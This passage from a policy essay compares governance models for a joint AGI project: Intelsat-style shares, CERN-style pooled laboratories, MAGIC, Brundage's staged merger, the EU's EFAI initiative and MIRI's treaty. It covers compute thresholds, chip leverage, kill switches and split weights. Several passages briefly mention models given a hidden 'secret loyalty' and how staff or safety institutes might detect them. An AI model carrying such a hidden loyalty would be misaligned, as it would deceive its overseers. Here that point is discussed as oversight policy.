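MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat remains a useful model despite several differences. AGI would be worth far more than satellite communications, so even a small share would be valuable, which could make agreement easier. It would also matter more to armed forces. During the Cold War, militaries built separate classified satellite networks, so Intelsat could concentrate on commercial service. Even then, American arms-export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military systems. Separating military and civilian uses of AGI would be harder, since one model could do both. MacAskill and Hadshar suggest limiting full technical access to a few trusted allies, which would make sharing safer but leave fewer countries able to check the project's work.

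Governments also know less about AI than they did about satellites. In the 1960s the US government controlled all American launchers and had paid for much of the early research. Private companies now own almost all the AI chips and employ most of the experts. Officials on the project's board would have to recruit people who could understand the contractors' work and notice problems.

An AGI project modeled on Intelsat could also concentrate power by removing competition between companies. Intelsat's American founders thought the likely alternative was an AT&T monopoly, so an international body offered more people a say without eliminating much competition. MacAskill's project would aim for at least a temporary monopoly, so the allies would gain votes, but the current competition between developers would be lost.

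MacAskill and Hadshar leave open whether members could enforce their commitments if one of them gained a decisive strategic advantage. Intelsat never faced this problem because a country that took over its satellites could have disrupted communications but would not have gained the means to dominate the other members.

### Would the United States join and stay?

The United States chose to share control of Intelsat without much foreign pressure. It wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and needed other countries to accept ground stations. MacAskill thinks a joint AGI project could offer the United States foreign talent, help with the cost and first claim on scarce chips. Allies could also pressure it by threatening to withhold chip-making equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival.

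Cost-sharing is probably a weak incentive for the United States, because private investors are already paying for American AI and the eight other founders would cover a fairly small part of the project. Access to chips matters more. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that American chipmakers cannot currently replace, which gives the Netherlands bargaining power that could last even after the United States has a large stock of chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling about every nine months, so a country without new supplies would soon fall behind. But Taiwan, home of the equally important chipmaker TSMC, would not be a founder, because MacAskill wants to make it easier for China to join. Without Taiwan, the founding group loses much of its leverage over Washington.

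MacAskill thinks an agreement is more likely if American leaders believe an intelligence explosion may be coming. Other governments would then fear losing all their power and might make threats that seem far-fetched today. But he thinks American leaders will more likely see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet, which would give them less reason to give up control and allies less reason to risk a confrontation.

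Keeping the United States in the project could be harder than persuading it to join. Intelsat's members could leave with three months' notice. MacAskill's draft has no procedure for leaving and relies on the kill switches and divided weights to make a takeover difficult. Shamir's secret sharing is one suitable way to divide control. It can split an encryption key into nine parts so that any six restore it and any five reveal nothing. This would protect stored weights, but a data centre must decrypt them to run the model, and someone who controlled the machines at that moment might copy them.

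A kill switch would not solve this problem if the copy had reached another site. Most of the world's AI compute is in the United States, and much of it would remain outside the project, where it could run a stolen model. MacAskill also leaves unclear whether one country could activate a switch alone. If it could, any founder could halt a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars. If several countries had to agree, the United States might have time to secure the building first. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the switches at all and suggests that each founder instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own.

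The draft includes a promise to reach a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat shows that a dominant country can keep such a promise, since the United States started with a majority of the votes and later accepted a 40% cap. But the United States had expected its technological lead to shrink. If AGI widens the American lead, the allies will have less bargaining power when they renegotiate, and the United States will benefit from any delay while the interim terms remain in force.

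### Would China accept?

MacAskill would invite China to buy shares but not to become a founder, because he assumes the United States would refuse. China would have no part in the founders' separate vote. Even if it bought all 23% on offer, it could not block a major decision alone, since that takes more than a third of the votes.

Intelsat's history supports MacAskill's caution about Taiwan. The government in Taipei withdrew in December 1976 and Beijing joined the following August, according to the list of members in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). MacAskill would let Taiwan invest under the name Chinese Taipei, as it does in the World Trade Organization. That might solve the diplomatic problem, but China would still have to accept American control of a technology it regards as vital to its security.

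The best inducement in the draft is the right of members to buy frontier chips, which China needs. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. But the United States restricts such sales to preserve its lead, so the offer would require it to abandon a central part of its China policy.

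The threat of losing AI-related trade also puts some pressure on China. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain. But existing controls have already imposed part of this penalty, and trade data suggest that smugglers have moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. To keep its good standing, China would also have to stop its developers from catching up when they are only months behind. It might agree to this if it expected to lose the race completely, but on present evidence it has better reasons to keep competing.

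A Chinese refusal to join would harm this project more than the Soviet refusal harmed Intelsat. The Soviet Union set up its own network, Intersputnik, which stayed small and did not stop Intelsat from operating. An AGI project with a serious rival could not safely take the long pauses that MacAskill wants its monopoly to allow.

### Is the training limit still useful?

The limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is high by legal standards. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) notes that the European Union applies extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP and that a US framework of the time used 10²⁶. Until recently, 10²⁷ was also beyond any known training run. The largest run Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or half the limit. Epoch AI reports that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year, which means it doubles roughly every five months.

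The frontier has now reached the limit. *AI Loops 101* (Parekh, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10²⁷ calculations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A run of that size no longer takes unusually long. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts OpenAI's Texas data centre at about 1.02 million H100-equivalents. If each performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 30% of that speed, the site could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 38 days.

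Other leading models need much less compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a statement from Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, including the later stages of training. A follow-up comment says this covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, though perhaps not the largest. Those models could use ten times as much compute without needing the project's permission. More compute also does not guarantee a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller competitors, despite its unusually large training run.

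All these comparisons are rough because developers rarely publish their figures. Ritchie (2026) warns in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 and that almost none exist for the leading models of the past year. A model that outsiders estimate at 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore be above the limit or far below it. The project would need access to developers' records and data centres to enforce any threshold.

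MacAskill expects the threshold to change as algorithms improve. By Anthropic's figures, even a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss most of its 2026 models, so the project would have to lower it further to stop members from building equivalent models outside the project. Each reduction would subject more companies and countries to inspection, and the United States could apparently make that decision alone.

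## Pooled public laboratories: the CERN model

CERN is the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve governments founded it in 1954 to do fundamental research that, as Chatham House notes, no single country could afford. Members contribute roughly in proportion to their national income, but each has one vote on the governing council. The founding treaty rules out military work and requires CERN to publish its results.

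A laboratory building AGI could hardly be as open as CERN. CERN's members lose almost nothing by sharing their findings, because particle physics has little immediate commercial or military value, but publishing an AGI's weights would give away the system itself.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, proposed a "CERN for AI" at a Geneva summit in 2017, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. People have since used the name for designs with little in common. The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that used it. They include a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an institute to test other developers' models, a way to secure computing power for Europe, and a joint project to build frontier models. These designs would affect the concentration of power in opposite ways, since some would close every other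 frontier project and others would add a competitor or build no frontier models.

### A laboratory with a legal monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an early and very strict version, in which the consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Governments would create it by treaty and prohibit everyone else from training a model with more than a fixed amount of compute. The suggested limit was 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in MacAskill's draft treaty. Leading developers now use far more, so the ban would stop their main work. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue.

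Members would order cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs above the limit and would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need little new monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' jobs. Enforcement works best when the developer and the cloud company are separate, as they mostly are for OpenAI and Anthropic. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be policing itself. Later, members would also keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The limit on training runs would fall over time, as MacAskill's would.

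The United States and China might start the consortium with a few supporters, but every country could join. Most members would enforce the ban and receive a share of the benefits without having access to the laboratory, where a small group of vetted scientists would do the sensitive research. The first benefits would be scientific discoveries such as medical treatments, which cost little to share once they exist. If the laboratory later built safe general-purpose systems, members would also share the economic gains.

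This membership is much broader than MacAskill's group of nine founders, but members would have fewer defined rights. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no voting rules, so a small country could not tell in advance whether it would have any influence over the only laboratory allowed to build AGI. A country that stayed out would lose both the benefits and its supply of chips.

The security rules would also make it hard for staff to check the project. They would work in separate compartments under constant vetting, face prison for revealing secrets, and be barred from similar work after leaving. These measures would make theft harder, but a researcher who suspected a colleague of giving a model a secret loyalty might see too little of the project to prove it, and could go to prison for telling an outsider. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a looser alternative, a network of fewer than ten laboratories,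 each with its own scientific direction. It would preserve some independent expertise but would be less secure.

The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes that one facility carry out all frontier training runs and a separate inspectorate supervise the release of its models. Only countries that accepted verifiable rules on computing could import large numbers of chips. The inspectorate would provide an outside check on the facility, although the same few governments could end up controlling both.

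### Merging by agreement

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, wants a similar concentration of technical work but would reach it gradually. His version of the project, which Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, calls one scenario among many, would pool the resources of countries and companies in a single civilian effort. It would have four overlapping stages:

1. Members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
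2. They work together on safety research and agree on the conditions for training stronger systems.
3. They combine computing power, engineers and algorithms to build AI well beyond human ability.
4. They distribute the benefits, mostly through remote access and weaker versions of the models.

Security comes first because pooling everyone's best methods in a badly protected place would make them easier to steal. The combined project would then need a large lead over everyone else, so that it could stop when a system looked dangerous. Companies could join gradually under Brundage's proposal, which does not rely on an immediate ban on rivals. One company might commit 1% of its compute and, once a second matched it, raise its share to 3%. Members could also sign commitments that took effect only once enough others had signed, so that nobody took a large risk alone.

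Brundage would like the United States to lead, with early help from almost the same allies as in MacAskill's plan and some kind of partnership with the EU. He thinks China's role must be addressed soon, and that open and successful work on security might persuade both China and the United States to cooperate. He has no firm answer on military uses or on how to divide commercial rights.

He accepts that a badly designed version could make the concentration of power much worse. He proposes centralising the technology while spreading decisions about it. Governments and the public would help set rules for how the AI behaves and how much risk the project could take, and the most serious decisions would need approval from a wider group. Randomly chosen citizens might make some of these decisions, partly because a member with a secret AI project could otherwise vote to slow the joint project.

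Brundage compares this to electricity, where governments let a utility have a monopoly but require it to serve everyone. The comparison depends on governments remaining stronger than the utility. A power company cannot use its product to defeat its regulator, but a project with AI well beyond human ability might. His more practical safeguards are strong whistleblower protection and clear records of who can change a model's goals. He also suggests dividing technical secrets among teams to limit leaks, but acknowledges that too much division could make the project impossible for outsiders to trust.

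### A competitor to American and Chinese developers

Most European proposals would build an additional laboratory and leave existing ones alone, so they would not centralise AI development.

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the International Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. The laboratory would begin with research on making AI reliable and understandable, with the means to work on the world's most advanced systems later. Some programme directors would fund outside teams, as they do at ARPA, the American defence research agency. In-house teams would do the work that needed close collaboration or tight security.

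The founding members would be countries in the EU and the wider European Economic Area, plus trusted research partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Membership tiers would let others join later without full access to the sensitive technology. Companies could contribute money and commission research, but member countries would keep ultimate control through a board of representatives. Two independent expert boards would advise them, one on whether the laboratory was following its mission and the other on training and releasing models.

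It would be a Joint Undertaking, a type of research body that the EU can create under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. A legal study for the Centre found that this form would combine public accountability with some of the flexibility of a start-up. It would also not require a new treaty like CERN's, but the body would be less independent of the EU institutions.

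The International Centre for Future Generations estimates the cost at €30–35 billion over three years, about a third of the EU's seven-year research fund, Horizon Europe. The money would come from the EU, member countries and private partners, with some income from licensing technology and renting out computers.

Martinet and colleagues make a broader case for a laboratory run by bridge powers. They argue that these powers could avoid choosing between dependency and weakness by combining what they already have. Their precedents are CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Airbus is the closer parallel, since European governments backed it to compete with established American manufacturers.

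Members would link existing and planned data centres for large training runs and share the costly first stage of training. They would pool specialised data and share the work of cleaning and labelling it. The laboratory would then concentrate on research that does not require matching American spending, and sell reliable systems to industries that want more control over their AI than foreign suppliers offer.

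Talent looks like the participating countries' strongest asset. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes people who have moved to the United States, and a pooled laboratory would have to persuade them to leave well-paid jobs where they have far more compute. Martinet and colleagues expect the pooled data centres to be sufficient for frontier models within a few years, but say keeping up would probably take much more investment.

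### Would the money be enough?

When the Centre published its blueprint, €30–35 billion was a large budget by frontier standards. The Centre estimated that buying and connecting 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units would cost about €400 million, or €80,000 each. At that price, the whole budget would buy roughly 400,000 units. Each does about as much work as four or five H100s, so the laboratory would have had the equivalent of 1.6 million to 2 million H100s. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

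The laboratory could not spend its whole budget on chips, however, and installing them would take time. OpenAI would have about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027 if its compute kept growing fourfold a year. Microsoft alone planned to invest $80 billion in infrastructure in 2025, far more than the laboratory's €10–12 billion a year. A European laboratory with this budget might have caught up with the frontier of 2025, but it would probably be well behind by the time it was fully running.

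The Centre responds that money does not decide who leads. It cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that came close to the leaders with relatively few resources, and training methods that rely less on copying large amounts of human writing. This is a reasonable argument for trying several unusual research directions, but a weaker reason to expect a pooled laboratory to stay at the frontier, because richer competitors can adopt a successful method and run it on more chips.

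### What Europe has built so far

The European Commission launched RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million from Horizon Europe. It pools computing power, data and researchers, mainly to advance AI and its use in science. The International Centre for Future Generations wanted RAISE to become a central hub with concentrated computing power and its own teams working on general-purpose models. The pilot's budget is about 0.3% of the cost of the Centre's proposed laboratory.

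The Commission is seeking far more money for data centres. In July 2026 it offered €10 billion in public funding for seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced chips, and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors (McNeil, 2026, *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*). The total is close to the Centre's budget, but it would pay for seven sites that companies bid to build, with no single research programme. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reported that only about €1 billion had been committed and that the chips would still be American. Europe would therefore gain computing capacity but remain exposed to American export decisions.

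Plans for a joint frontier laboratory advanced more slowly. The Commission had announced a Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 to bring Europe's leading companies and researchers together. On December 2, 2026, seven countries launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission's support. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists the founders as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. Their non-profit laboratory will combine public computing time with private money. It will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that private partners have promised €800 million over five years.

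EFAI would get about 100 million hours of GPU time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), equivalent to running about 11,400 chips nonstop. If the chips perform like H100s and training uses 30% of their peak speed, a year's allowance comes to about 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory could therefore match the training compute Anthropic reports for most of its frontier models, but only by using the whole year's allowance on one model, leaving none for the many experiments that precede a successful training run. Its interest in new approaches, such as models of the physical world, is therefore sensible, since it could not outcompete larger developers by repeating what they already do.

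Holger Hoos, who also helped write Martinet and colleagues' plan, and Morten Irgens had already complained about the Commission's use of the CERN name. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, published in Science|Business, they write that none of the Commission's initiatives contains a real CERN for AI. They attribute CERN's success partly to its founding treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and stable funding. CERN also takes only public money, to keep private interests out of its decisions, and each member country sends both a scientist and a political representative to its council.

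EFAI fails the test of public funding, since private partners are providing most of the announced money. This need not give them control, but it gives them influence if the laboratory depends on them for its next round of funding. To meet Hoos and Irgens's standard, European governments would have to find much larger sums themselves, and so far they have not done so.

A group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former competition commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants a much bigger European effort, with a target of 15% of world AI compute by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). Europe would have to triple its share while the American total was also growing quickly. Even then, a common laboratory could use the new capacity only if governments reserved part of it for frontier training.

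### Research centres without frontier models

Several smaller projects share resources without trying to build AGI. Switzerland launched the decentralised International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), which ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes as pooling computing power, data and talent. The EU's scientific advisers proposed a similarly distributed institute, EDIRAS. SwissCore's *CERN for AI aims to boost EU competitiveness* contrasts it with the more centralised plan from the Centre for Future Generations.

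A joint centre could also specialise in safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) distinguishes an AI Safety Project, which would bring leading researchers together to make AI safer, from a Frontier AI Collaborative, which would widen access to the most advanced systems. A safety project would not change the number of AGI developers, but it could spread expertise to people outside the companies, which would help governments detect dangerous or secretly loyal models. Without frontier models of its own, it would need the companies' permission to study theirs, unless the law required access.

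### A treaty before a laboratory?

In 2026, some advocates of binding limits on AI called the CERN idea a distraction. They argued that the politically realistic version is a new laboratory that would remain two or three generations behind the leading companies and do little for safety. They thought merging those companies and pausing competing work would help much more, but saw almost no chance that the companies would agree. In their view, safety suffers mainly from a lack of enforcement and political will, which another research centre would not supply.

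They would begin with a treaty that sets "red lines" no developer may cross, and then create an inspectorate modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Governments and companies have already taken small steps in this direction. At Seoul in 2024, leading developers voluntarily promised to define the levels of risk they would treat as intolerable, though they could choose those levels themselves.

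The history of arms control does not clearly support this order. The IAEA began work in 1957, more than a decade before the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect and gave the agency's inspectors a much larger job. Ozone protection is a better precedent. Countries signed a general convention in 1985, agreed on specific limits in the Montreal Protocol two years later, and tightened them as the science improved.

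Supporters of joint laboratories see room for partial cooperation and for other institutions alongside a laboratory. Brundage thinks a few companies and countries could achieve a good deal on security and safety without a full merger. The first stage of his plan would also help a treaty, since its secure chips and monitoring methods could let inspectors check what a data centre was doing. The Centre for Future Generations argues that Europe will struggle to shape AI if it does not build any. Hausenloy and colleagues expect a joint laboratory to work alongside auditors and other international bodies.

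They can also point to some interest within the industry. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every other company agreed to one, and that he had long hoped for scientific collaboration as AGI approached, according to New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). That condition is hard to meet, because one company's refusal would release all the others. Brundage's conditional commitments could help companies that want to stop but fear doing so alone, but they would not restrain a company that prefers to race, which is why advocates of a treaty want legal enforcement.

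The critics are right that a laboratory several generations behind would barely affect the safety of frontier systems, but it might still affect the distribution of power. A hospital or government with an adequate European model could keep working if an American supplier cut off its access to a better one. This protection would shrink if an intelligence explosion made a lead of a few months decisive.

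The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, proposes halting the race without creating a joint AGI project. Its draft agreement of November 2025 calls for a coalition led by the United States and China to prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested. Governments would track AI chips, inspect their use, and ban research that brought superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems that were considered safe.

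MIRI's plan would allow nobody to build superintelligence, so it avoids the problem of who should control the only authorised laboratory. It would still give governments extensive powers over chips and research, and the two leading countries would have the most influence over how the coalition used those powers. MIRI's researchers think the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. Delay would make the agreement harder to enforce as algorithms improve. A ban on research is also much harder to verify than a limit on large data centres.
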